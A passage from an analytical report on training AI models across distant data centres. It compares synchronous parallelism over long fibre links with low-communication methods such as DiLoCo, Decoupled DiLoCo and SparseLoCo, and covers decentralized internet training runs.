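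| Dense, based on a real Meta job | 100,000 (simulated) | Four times Meta's usual oversubscription | Data parallelism, by up to 7% |

The results follow from what each method sends. Data-parallel traffic grows with the number of parameters, including those of every expert, while pipeline-parallel traffic grows with the batch and doesn't change when experts are added.

If a model's layers are split between two sites at a single point, pipeline parallelism sends less data than data parallelism when the model has more parameters than the number of tokens in a batch multiplied by the number of values sent per token. With 63 million tokens per batch and 10,000 values per token, the two methods send the same amount of data at 630 billion parameters. Many large mixture-of-experts models are above that size, while dense models are usually below it.

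The same reasoning explains why batch size mattered in Meta's tests. Li and colleagues started the dense model with batches of 176 sequences, where data parallelism was faster than pipeline parallelism. The difference disappeared at 88 sequences, and pipeline parallelism was faster with smaller batches.

The data usually crosses between buildings more than once. To keep every chip busy, Meta's engineers assign the layers to the pipeline stages in rotation. Each token's results then pass back and forth between buildings, with hundreds of exchanges per step. Li and colleagues also tried a schedule that goes through the stages in order and then back again. It needs more computing time but fewer crossings, and it was faster than the first schedule once oversubscription exceeded 1:8.

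A follower with a mixture-of-experts model and little bandwidth might therefore prefer pipeline parallelism. Its advantage shrinks as the number of sites grows, because more of the boundaries between stages fall on long links. In Meta's simulations, spreading the same job over more buildings slowed pipeline parallelism more than data parallelism.

### From ten kilometres to a thousand

Meta expects to need longer links soon. Li and colleagues say that power limits are forcing the company to spread future training runs over several regions, some possibly more than 200 km apart. Kan and colleagues list "2000km+ scale-across" among the highlights of Meta's past year, which could refer to a plan, a network or a finished training run.

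To prepare for this, Meta built a test network with spools of fibre up to 500 km long. The tests at that distance only timed single messages between two chips and gradient exchanges among 16, and did not train a model. When Li and colleagues compared ways of training on this network, they set the distance between the clusters to 10 km.

The timings were mostly reassuring, since exchange time rose in proportion to distance. Large messages used the link most efficiently. If a chip sends 8 megabytes and then waits for them to arrive 500 km away, it cannot average more than about 3 gigabytes per second, however fast the link is. Exchanges of 2 gigabytes avoid most of this waiting, but those among 16 chips needed manual tuning at distances over 100 km.

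Distance slows training more when the network loses data. Li and colleagues simulated a dense model on 100,000 chips and raised the delay on each link from 50 microseconds to 1,000, which corresponds to about 200 km of fibre. Training steps took 7% longer with data parallelism between buildings and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism. When they assumed that the network loses one packet in 5,000, the same increase in delay made steps 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with pipeline parallelism.

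The reason is that a sender can detect a loss only after a signal comes back from the far end. Under the protocol Li and colleagues simulated, which is standard for this kind of network, it then resends the lost packet and everything after it. Epoch AI assumed a more efficient protocol and a very low error rate, so it found that losses would add only about a millisecond. Meta's links between regions, however, lose packets more than 20 times as often as the networks inside its buildings. Li and colleagues suggest sending some data twice, or adding error-correcting codes, so that the receiver can repair a loss without waiting for the sender to resend the data.

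Engineers could probably do better over 200 km than these simulations suggest. The simulated job used fully sharded data parallelism, so parameters as well as gradients crossed the long links. On 64 chips, Li and colleagues tried the hybrid version, which sends only gradients between buildings. It used more memory, so they had to halve the microbatches, which made training slightly slower on moderately oversubscribed links, but at 1:16 oversubscription the hybrid version was 7% faster.

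Nvidia used a similar arrangement over a much greater distance. It first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data centre. It then split the same number equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%, so the split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed.

The software first adds up the gradients within each site, leaving each chip with one slice of the site's total. The sites exchange these slices over the long link, and then the chips within each site share the finished result, so the link carries each site's total instead of separate gradients from every group of chips. The software also splits the transfers into chunks and sends them while the chips are computing.

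A round trip between the two data centres took 21 ms, about twice as long as light needs for 2,000 km of fibre. Cables seldom follow the shortest route, and equipment adds some delay. If latency in Epoch AI's ring were higher by the same factor, the exchange would take around 240 ms, right at the 5% limit.

Nvidia's test is the best public evidence here that synchronous training can work over 1,000 km, but it used only 3,072 chips. Even if they were H100s, that is less than half a percent of the computing power at the largest site. With many more chips and the same batch size, the exchange would take up a larger part of each step. Nvidia doesn't report the link's bandwidth, the run's length or the model's quality. It also sells the chips and develops the software, so an independent replication would be very valuable.

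### Microsoft's network between states

Microsoft is connecting far more chips over similar distances. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* announced that a dedicated optical network connected its new Fairwater site in Atlanta with the one in Wisconsin. Each Fairwater site has room for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the two sites roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart.

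Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that land and power constraints now make it necessary to spread the work over distant sites. The company laid some of the fibre for its network and reused some it had bought years before, and it says the total is 120,000 miles. Telecom companies usually count each strand in a cable separately, and by that count Epoch AI's ring would have about 716,000 miles, six times as much. Microsoft hasn't built anything on the scale of Epoch AI's design, but it has come much closer than a follower needs to.

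Microsoft executives say the purpose is to train a single model. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, describes a network of sites that all support one job. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that developers must be able to train across regions, and that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". His remark suggests that in late 2025 the problem was still in the near future.

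Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft or a customer has trained across both sites. The Wisconsin site was also still under construction at the time. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had finished its first data centre there. Microsoft therefore has a network and a plan for training across Fairwater sites, but it has not yet published a result.

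The network would be useful even if no single run ever spanned both states. Microsoft says that training now consists of several kinds of work, such as pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from text), reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data, and that the network lets it move these between sites to keep its chips busy. Data Center Frontier expects pre-training to stay at one site while other work moves elsewhere, but its article was partly written by an AI tool and gives no source for this point, so it is weak evidence about Microsoft's intentions. Still, dividing the work this way is cheaper than a joint run across two distant sites, and a developer who did so could still attempt a joint run later.

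### Equipment for smaller companies

Meta and Microsoft can design their own networks, but most companies that follow them would have to buy one. Suppliers have begun to offer equipment for scale-across training. Tom's Hardware reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing high-capacity routers, switching chips and optical connections for clusters at different sites. Google wants its Virgo network to make all the data centres on a campus work as a single system.

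Some hardware made for short distances performs badly on long ones. A network card has to keep track of the data it has sent until the other end confirms receipt. Li and colleagues give the example of an Nvidia card that can track about 2 megabytes per connection when it spreads packets over several paths. With a delay of one millisecond, this limits each connection to 16 Gbps, a small fraction of what the card can otherwise send. Engineers can open more connections or send each stream along one path, but they have to know the problem exists. A follower would need people with this kind of experience as well as the fibre.

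In September 2026, the network software company DriveNets described a link it had built with WhiteFiber, which runs data centres for AI. Haim (2026), in *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment*, calls it the first commercial deployment of its kind. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), from the storage company WEKA, reports 136 Tbps over 83 km of dark fibre (installed but unused cable), with a round-trip time of 0.9 ms. DriveNets and WEKA both supplied parts of the system, and neither names a model trained on it.

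If the figures are right, the link could exchange the gradient in the DeepSeek-V3 example in about 80 ms of a 37-second step. It would also provide about three quarters of the 185 Tbps needed for the run with a hundred times more computation. WhiteFiber's two data centres are much closer together than a follower's might be, and a longer route would need more amplifiers and better protection against lost packets.

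A company following Meta without access to private fibre would have to reduce the traffic between its sites, for instance by synchronising them less often. Meta has so far avoided such methods because they change the course of training and would make its models harder to develop and debug. Li and colleagues say they will consider these methods once the methods are ready for production.

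## The case for sites that synchronise only rarely

Low-communication training, which Meta has put off, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their copies. A developer can then connect the sites with ordinary rented network capacity instead of dedicated fibre. In newer versions, the other sites can also keep training when one breaks down. But the developer loses the guarantee that the run is mathematically equivalent to training on a single cluster, so only experiments can show whether the model turns out as good.

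### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for updating a model from the gradient of one batch at a time. In local SGD, each copy of the model takes several SGD steps on its own data, and then all the copies adopt the average of their parameters.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, traces the idea of synchronising only rarely back to 1993. Researchers later used it for federated learning, where many devices, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. In 2019, researchers in that field proposed using two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. An inner optimiser trains each copy of the model, and an outer optimiser sets how far the parameters move when the copies merge.

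Arthur Douillard and others at Google DeepMind adapted this scheme to language models in 2023 and called it DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. A copy that trains on its own between merges is a replica. Each round of DiLoCo has four parts:

1. All replicas start from the same parameters.
2. Each replica takes *H* inner steps on its own share of the text, using a standard optimiser for language models.
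3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from its old ones, and the sites average these differences. The result is the outer gradient.
4. The outer optimiser uses the outer gradient to update the old parameters, and every replica starts the next round from the result.

For *M* replicas, with θ<sub>old</sub> for the parameters at the last merge and θ<sub>1</sub> to θ<sub>*M*</sub> for those the replicas have reached since, the two formulas are:

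Δ = [(θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>1</sub>) + … + (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>*M*</sub>)] / *M*

θ<sub>new</sub> = OuterOpt(θ<sub>old</sub>, Δ)

The outer gradient Δ is the average change in the replicas' parameters, with the sign reversed because optimisers subtract gradients. It is not strictly a gradient, because it is not calculated from the model's errors. The inner optimiser's running records, which take up more memory than the parameters, stay at each site.

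### One merge in numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter, which starts at 1.00 at each of two sites. After 100 inner steps, it has reached 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. It has fallen by 0.10 and 0.06, so the outer gradient, which is the average of these changes, is 0.08. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.92, the average of the two sites' values, which is what local SGD would use.

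DiLoCo's outer optimiser goes further, using a technique called Nesterov momentum. It keeps a running total of past outer gradients and shrinks this total a little before adding each new one. With a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.7, the first merge works out as follows:

running total = 0.9 × 0 + 0.08 = 0.08

move = 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) = 0.106

new parameter = 1.00 − 0.106 = 0.894

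The merged parameter has moved further than it did at either site. If the next round also gives an outer gradient of 0.08, the second move is 0.152. If the outer gradient stays at 0.08 for many rounds, the moves approach 0.56, seven times what plain averaging would give. But if it changes sign every round, the moves settle at about 0.083 in alternating directions and cancel out. Momentum therefore amplifies changes much more when they persist from round to round.

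Momentum probably helps because averaging shortens the replicas' updates. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the updates from different replicas, called outer gradients, are almost at right angles to one another. The average of eight equally long updates at right angles is only about 35% as long as each of them. Much of each update reflects the particular text the replica saw in that round. Averaging reduces this noise, and momentum then lengthens the averaged update in directions that recur from round to round. In the original DiLoCo experiments, models trained with Nesterov momentum were much better than models trained with plain averaging.

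The amount of shortening also depends on the number of replicas, so a developer who adds a site would have to tune the outer optimiser again. Douillard, Rush and colleagues therefore average the lengths of the moves separately from their directions, so that the merged move stays about as long as those of the replicas. In a test with 16 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5. It made less difference with eight replicas.

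### How much bandwidth rare merging saves

Two sites that train a model with 100 billion parameters using data parallelism each send the other 1.6 terabits when they synchronise, at 16 bits per value. If they synchronise after every 5-second step, they need at least 320 Gbps in each direction. Synchronising every 100 steps instead lowers the average to 3.2 Gbps, because they send the same data only every 500 seconds. Rounding each value to 4 bits cuts the average to 0.8 Gbps.

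Latency hardly matters when sites synchronise this rarely. A 100-millisecond round trip, long enough for a link between continents, is 2% of a 5-second step but only 0.02% of a 500-second round.

The average is misleading for the original version of DiLoCo, though, because the sites send nothing for 500 seconds and then send everything at once while their chips wait. Over a 3.2 Gbps link, the transfer would take another 500 seconds, so the chips would be idle half the time. The table shows the bandwidth the sites need to keep the waiting to 5% of the computing time.

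| Method | Average traffic in each direction | Link needed if the chips wait |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 320 Gbps | 6,400 Gbps |
| Merging every 100 steps, 16-bit values | 3.2 Gbps | 64 Gbps |
| Merging every 100 steps, 4-bit values | 0.8 Gbps | 16 Gbps |

### Streaming DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo, which a team at Google published in 2025, reduces the required bandwidth to near the average by cutting the model into fragments and merging them at different times. In the example, the developer could split the model into 100 fragments of a billion parameters each and merge one at each step. Each fragment would still merge once every 100 steps, but the link would carry 16 gigabits per step instead of 1.6 terabits at the end of the round.

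The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and they receive the merged version a few steps later. In tests, this short delay changed the model's quality very little. Because the chips don't have to wait, a link of 3.2 Gbps is enough, or 0.8 Gbps with 4-bit values. A 10 Gbps business line could easily carry this traffic.

By the time a merged fragment arrives, the replica has changed its own version. With two replicas and delays of ten steps or more, Streaming DiLoCo worked well when each replica averaged the merged fragment with its own. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that with more replicas it is better to overwrite the local version. This discards what the replica has learned in that fragment since sending it, but the merged version is more valuable because it combines the work of more replicas.

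How a developer divides the model also affects the traffic. The 2025 version grouped whole layers, so a model with fewer layers than steps in a round would send nothing at some steps and a lot at others. The method in the 2026 paper instead sorts the model's blocks of parameters by size and adds each block to whichever fragment is smallest so far. The largest fragment is then at most a third bigger than it would be under the best possible division. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, both methods gave models of similar quality.

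Four bits is close to the limit for this simple kind of rounding. For a model of the same size, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the error on unseen text by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32% and going to 1 bit raised it by 83%. Even at 4 bits, the average score on image benchmarks fell from 36.6 to 34.4, though a single benchmark accounted for about half of the drop. A developer who needs to send less data would have to merge less often or use a more sophisticated form of compression.

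### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every replica to take its steps at the same pace, so a slow or broken site holds up the others. Google removed this requirement in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compare the choice to one in database design, where a designer can't guarantee both that all copies stay identical and that the system keeps running when part of the network fails. Synchronous training keeps the copies identical, while Decoupled DiLoCo lets them differ so that training can continue.

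Each replica (a "learner" in the paper) trains without waiting for anything. A central program, the synchroniser, keeps the official version of the parameters and performs the outer steps. These steps take little arithmetic, so the synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, which the team considers more reliable than the training chips. After every inner step, each replica reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.

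When it is time to merge a fragment, the synchroniser waits only for a minimum number of replicas, called the quorum. In most of Google's tests, the quorum was one. Merging with so few replicas wastes the work of the others, so the synchroniser then uses any spare time to let more of them join. The spare time is:

spare time = (steps allowed for the merge × length of a step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge)

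If steps last 5 seconds and the merge may take two steps, there are 10 seconds available. If the quorum takes 3 seconds and the merge itself takes 4, 3 seconds are left. The synchroniser uses part of that time as a grace window and keeps the rest as a safety margin.

The replicas that take part have usually done different amounts of work, so the synchroniser gives each a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

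The first factor gives more weight to replicas that have processed more text. The second gives more weight to those with larger batches, which produce more precise gradients. If two replicas both use batches of a million tokens, one that has taken 20 steps counts twice as much as one that has taken 10.

This formula could cause trouble for a follower with sites of very different sizes. Suppose one site has four times as many chips as the other and uses them to process batches four times as large in the same time. Its weight would be 16 times as large, because both its batch size and the total text it processed are four times as large. The small site would do a fifth of the work but have only about 6% of the influence on the merged model. If the large site instead took four times as many steps with equal batches, its weight would be only four times as large, in proportion to the work done.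 Google's tests don't cover sites this unequal, so a follower would have to check which arrangement trains better.

### Bringing a site back

A replica that stalls for a few steps continues with slightly outdated parameters and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a longer failure, it must copy the parameters and the inner optimiser's state from a healthy replica before resuming. The other replicas keep training during the transfer, and the returning replica stores the merged fragments it receives and applies them afterwards.

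This copy is about three times the size of the model, and it has to arrive within one full cycle of merges, or the rest of the run may have to wait. For the model with 100 billion parameters, the copy is 4.8 terabits at 16 bits per value, and sending it within 500 seconds takes 9.6 Gbps on top of the regular merging traffic. Even with 4-bit merges, the total is slightly more than a 10 Gbps line can carry. A follower should therefore choose a link based on how quickly it wants to bring a site back, because merging needs much less bandwidth.

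A developer can use the same procedure to add chips that are free only part of the time. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, describes this as a way to use idle computing power wherever it is. The team tested it on a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent replicas and up to twelve temporary ones, which were available for half of the run's total computation to imitate a cycle of day and night. With all twelve, Decoupled DiLoCo's run took 62% of its original time, compared with 80% for data parallelism. With just one extra replica, data parallelism became 7% slower because regrouping took time, while Decoupled DiLoCo became 10% faster.

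These times for Decoupled DiLoCo are almost exactly what perfect scaling would give, since doing half the work at normal speed and half at four times the speed takes 62.5% of the original time. Either adding replicas caused almost no overhead, or the reported times leave out some that a real operator would face.

### Hardware failures and goodput

Keeping the rest of the system running when a chip fails becomes more valuable as clusters grow. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. A basic synchronous run stops each time. An elastic run regroups and continues with the remaining chips, but regrouping also takes time.

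Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated this with up to 2.4 million chips. Their program generates random failures, removes the group of chips containing each failed chip, and returns the group after a random delay. Regrouping takes tens of seconds. The table shows the resulting goodput, the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful training steps.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
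|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 99% | 93% | 86% |

With 1.2 million chips, a run that needs 100 days of useful training would take about 114 days with eight replicas (88% useful time) and 172 days as an elastic synchronous run (58%). In the announcement, Douillard compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for a non-elastic run. The comparison with 58% is fairer, because Google already uses elastic training.

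A failure interrupts only the replica it occurs in, so each replica behaves like a smaller cluster. The team's rule of thumb is that a run with eight replicas has the same goodput as a single synchronous run with an eighth of the chips. The table fits this well, since eight replicas with 1.2 million chips in total and one elastic run with 150,000 chips both reach 88%.

By the same rule, an elastic run with about 19,000 chips should already reach 98% goodput. A follower with a cluster of that size therefore has little goodput to gain, and would use DiLoCo mainly because it needs little bandwidth. The leaders, with hundreds of thousands of chips, have more goodput to gain, even if they train at a single site.

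The team also chose the failure rate of one per chip per year arbitrarily and calls it aggressive. More reliable chips would narrow the difference. On the other hand, the simulation covers only chip failures, and sites far apart can also lose their link or their power. Decoupled DiLoCo could then continue with the remaining sites, a benefit the simulated goodput doesn't include.

Developers can also make synchronous runs cope better with failures. Nvidia's *Enhancing Goodput in Large-Scale LLM Training with Nonuniform Tensor Parallelism* lists restarting quickly from a saved copy and keeping spare chips ready. It also describes an experimental method for groups of chips that split each layer between them (tensor parallelism). When one chip fails, the others divide its share and can draw extra power to make up for the lost speed. A developer at one site could adopt such methods without changing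 how the model learns, so Decoupled DiLoCo's advantage over the best synchronous system may be smaller than the table suggests.

### Whether the model is as good

The team trained real models on thousands of chips at most and applied simulated chip failures to the training. The models are lighter versions of Google's Gemma 4 and learned from both text and images. In the main tests, eight replicas trained at once, and each of 24 fragments merged once every 24 steps.

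Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism on benchmarks for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and for two mixture-of-experts models that use 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token. The team found the mixture-of-experts result more surprising, because routers in these models are trained to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and each replica could balance only its own tokens.

The longest run with simulated failures trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Data parallelism without failures averaged 70.1 on the text benchmarks. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8, both without failures and with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips. On images, data parallelism scored 58.7, while Decoupled DiLoCo scored 58.8 without failures and 58.6 with them. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

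More training seems to help. Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly lower on text with a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 billion tokens (54.4 against 55.1), but slightly higher with 1.3 trillion tokens (64.9 against 64.5). The team says its results also agree with earlier scaling laws for DiLoCo. Going from eight replicas to 16 made the small model slightly worse.

The team also gave three of the 5-billion-parameter models the same light post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The results varied much more:

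| Benchmark | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| Knowledge in several languages | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues interpret this as comparable performance. That seems fair for the average, but it is hard to explain why rare merging would make a model so much better at school mathematics. The large differences in both directions suggest that a single run of each kind is a poor test. The results rule out a collapse after post-training, but not a moderate loss in a particular skill, such as the drop of about three points in professional knowledge.

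Acker and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with their own version of DiLoCo, and even before post-training it was worse than a model trained with data parallelism. The Google team takes this as a sign that the details of the method matter. If so, a follower would need people who can get these details right, much as it would need network engineers for a synchronous run.

The tests are also very small compared with frontier runs. Training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, using the common approximation of six operations per parameter for each token. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Merging every 24 steps is also about four times as frequent as in the 100-step example above, so the results don't show that a developer could save as much bandwidth as in that example without losing quality.

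### Sites with different chips

Rare merging also makes it easier to combine chips from different years or makers. Replicas that don't wait for each other can run at their own speed, as long as the merging accounts for the differences.

Google tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, with eight replicas on two generations of its TPU chips. The slowest replica was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation.

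| How the synchroniser waited | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| For one replica, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| For one replica, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without a grace window, the synchroniser often merged with only one replica at a time, and the model became much worse even though no chip was idle. Goodput alone is therefore a poor measure for this kind of training, because it counts the time chips spend on steps regardless of how much the model learns from them. With the grace window, the run kept its perfect goodput and reached about the same quality as the run that waited for every replica.

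Douillard points out that new chips don't arrive everywhere at the same time, so a developer who can mix generations has more computing power for a single run. But an 18% difference in speed is modest compared with the gap between successive generations, which can be a factor of two or more. The grace window can't make up for a difference that large if it lasts at most one step, so the slow replicas would miss some merges or have to process smaller batches.

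Synchronous training can also use mixed hardware if the network is fast enough. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on a cluster with chips from both makers. The chips sent data directly to each other, without first copying it into their host computers' memory, and the cluster reached up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system. A follower with mixed chips at one site therefore doesn't need DiLoCo just because its chips differ. DiLoCo becomes more attractive when the chips are also far apart, because only merged parameters have to pass between them.

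### A run across four regions

The Google team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with one replica in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Douillard's announcement says that the links between the regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps, which data centres can often get from existing connections.

The run was about as fast as one using the same method with all replicas in one data centre. If the team split the model into 24 fragments, as in its other tests, each fragment had about 500 million parameters. At 16 bits per value, a fragment takes between 1.6 and 4 seconds to cross a link of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to the paper, the whole merge reliably fitted within a single computing step, so the chips didn't have to wait for it.

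Data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because they made no effort to reserve more bandwidth, as a developer would for a large run. Nvidia's run between Chicago and Virginia kept over 96% of its speed with data parallelism. The experiment therefore shows that DiLoCo works where bandwidth is scarce, but provides little evidence on whether it is faster than synchronous training over good fibre. It also tested speed rather than quality, and the evidence for equal quality comes from the smaller models.

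The announcement also charts simulation results in which data parallelism needs 198 Gbps across eight data centres and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps. The lower figure probably assumes 4-bit values, because the paper's simulations give roughly four times that bandwidth for 16-bit merges. The rest of the difference comes from merging rarely and being able to send data during computation.

### Debugging a run that never repeats itself

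Meta avoided low-communication methods on the grounds that they make models harder to develop and debug. Decoupled DiLoCo adds to this problem because which replicas take part in a merge depends on small differences in timing, so two runs with the same settings will produce different models. An engineer who sees the model suddenly get worse can't simply rerun the same steps to find the cause.

Google's answer is to record every event that affects training, including which replicas joined each merge, how many tokens they had processed and when they failed. Engineers can replay this record to get the same parameters, down to the last bit. The team used the same system to create artificial records for its simulated failures.

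Replaying only works if every replica takes part exactly as it did before. If one breaks down during the replay, the others can't continue, and the engineers have to go back to a saved copy. Saving copies is also more complicated when the replicas are at different steps, because the saved parameters have to belong together. The team solves this with a method from the 1980s for taking consistent snapshots of distributed systems.

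These tools address part of Meta's objection by letting engineers reproduce a fault, but a developer still has to tune additional settings, such as the time between merges, the outer learning rate and the grace window. A follower that gets a setting wrong in a very large run may lose more than it saved on the link, so it would probably want to try the settings on smaller models first.

### Other ways to merge

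Researchers have varied almost every part of DiLoCo. Jovanović and colleagues (2026) combine rare merging with low-rank updates, which describe a change to many parameters with far fewer numbers. Others replace the inner optimiser or send only part of the outer gradient. Projects that pool machines over the public internet, such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, use methods related to DiLoCo.

With gossip merging, replicas don't all have to merge at once. In NoLoCo, a version proposed by Kolehmainen and colleagues in 2025, each replica merges with one randomly chosen partner at a time. Suppose the replicas at four sites have values of 0.90, 0.94, 0.84 and 0.88 for the same parameter. Averaging the first two and the last two gives 0.92 and 0.86. If each site then merges with one from the other pair, all four reach 0.89, the average of the original values. In practice, the sites keep training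 between merges and the partners are random, so their parameters stay close but never become identical.

This spares a large group of replicas from waiting for its slowest connection, but it does little for a follower with two or three sites. With two sites, the random partner is always the same, and the method becomes ordinary merging. Such a follower might benefit more from a hierarchy, proposed by Kim and colleagues in 2025, in which replicas in the same region merge often over good links and the regions merge less often. A company with three data centres in one country and one abroad could then use its domestic fibre and rent a small connection to the site abroad.

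## The case for pooling many owners' machines over the public internet

In the arrangements described so far, one company owns the sites or has them under contract. Several young companies want to train models on machines that belong to many owners and are connected only by the public internet. No participant would need a large site, and together they could train a model that none of them could afford alone.

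Epoch AI attributes the vision of pooling many owners' machines to Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research. Long (2024) wrote in *Decentralized Training Looms*, for Pluralis, that the goal was a publicly owned competitor to the few companies that control the best models. He thought the price of training mattered little, because users switch to the best model and a worldwide pool of machines could outgrow any single company's. Nous Research says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that its mission is to open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) write in *Covenant-72B* that their company, Covenant AI, wants anyone to be able to join a training run without permission.

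When many owners pool their machines over the public internet, the links are slow, machines join and leave without warning, and some participants may cheat. A company training across its own sites mostly avoids these problems.

### Four runs and their size

The table shows the estimated computation for four training runs, calculated as six operations per parameter per token. The last column compares each run with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

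| Run | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |

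*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP for Pluralis-8B, slightly more than the formula gives. In their March 2026 report, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, still took about seven times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

INTELLECT-1 had the simplest design. Up to 14 participants each trained a replica on a server of eight H100s, using DiLoCo, and merged the replicas every 100 steps. They rounded the outer gradients to 8 bits per value. Epoch AI reports about 38 minutes of computing followed by 7 minutes of communication, while Lidin and colleagues put the communication at 8.3 minutes, so the chips were computing 82 to 84% of the time.

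In an all-reduce among 14 participants, each one sends about 150 gigabits for a model of this size. To do that in 7 minutes, a participant needs an upload speed of around 350 Mbps, about six times that of a typical home connection.

### Compression with error feedback

Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, and its participants merged their updates every 30 steps instead of every 100. They could merge more often because they used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that compresses the outer gradient much more.

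SparseLoCo cuts the outer gradient into chunks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest in each chunk. Each of these gets 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the chunk, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. For one chunk, the saving is:

uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

The compressed version is 146 times smaller, or would be 73 times smaller if compared with 16-bit values. Positions take up most of the message. A more compact encoding could shorten each position to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it took too long to run.

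If each peer simply threw away the other 98% of the values, parameters that change slowly might never change at all. Error feedback prevents this. Each peer keeps a memory of what it has not yet sent and adds most of it back before choosing the next values:

candidate = 0.95 × memory + outer gradient

sent = the largest values of the candidate, rounded to 2 bits

new memory = candidate − sent

Suppose a peer can send only one of two values each round, and the outer gradient is always 0.50 for the first parameter and 0.30 for the second. Without a memory, the peer would always send the first. With one, the second parameter's candidate grows to 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.585 in the second round. This exceeds 0.50, so the peer sends it and saves the first parameter's 0.50 for later. The memory also keeps the rounding errors, which is why values as coarse as 2 bits can work.

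Error feedback can go wrong when connections fail. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, describes an earlier run in which machines updated their error-feedback memory even when the exchange had failed. Pluralis added a backup, which a machine reloads after a failed exchange.

After compression, a Covenant-72B update is about 15.8 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. Each peer uploads its update to cloud storage, and the others download it from there. Lidin and colleagues report that each round averaged 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. They report that each peer's connection was limited to 110 Mbps for uploads and 500 Mbps for downloads.

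Those speeds are too slow to transfer the updates in the reported 70 seconds. At 110 Mbps, uploading one update takes 143 seconds, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbps takes about ten minutes. The chips would then compute only about 60% of the time. The 70 seconds would be roughly right if the limits were in megabytes per second rather than megabits, which is eight times faster. The run probably lost little time to communication but used connections that few homes have.

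SparseLoCo also makes each peer download more data as the number of peers grows, which ordinary all-reduce avoids. Each peer chooses different parameters to send, so the updates do not combine into one short message, and every peer has to download all the other peers' updates.

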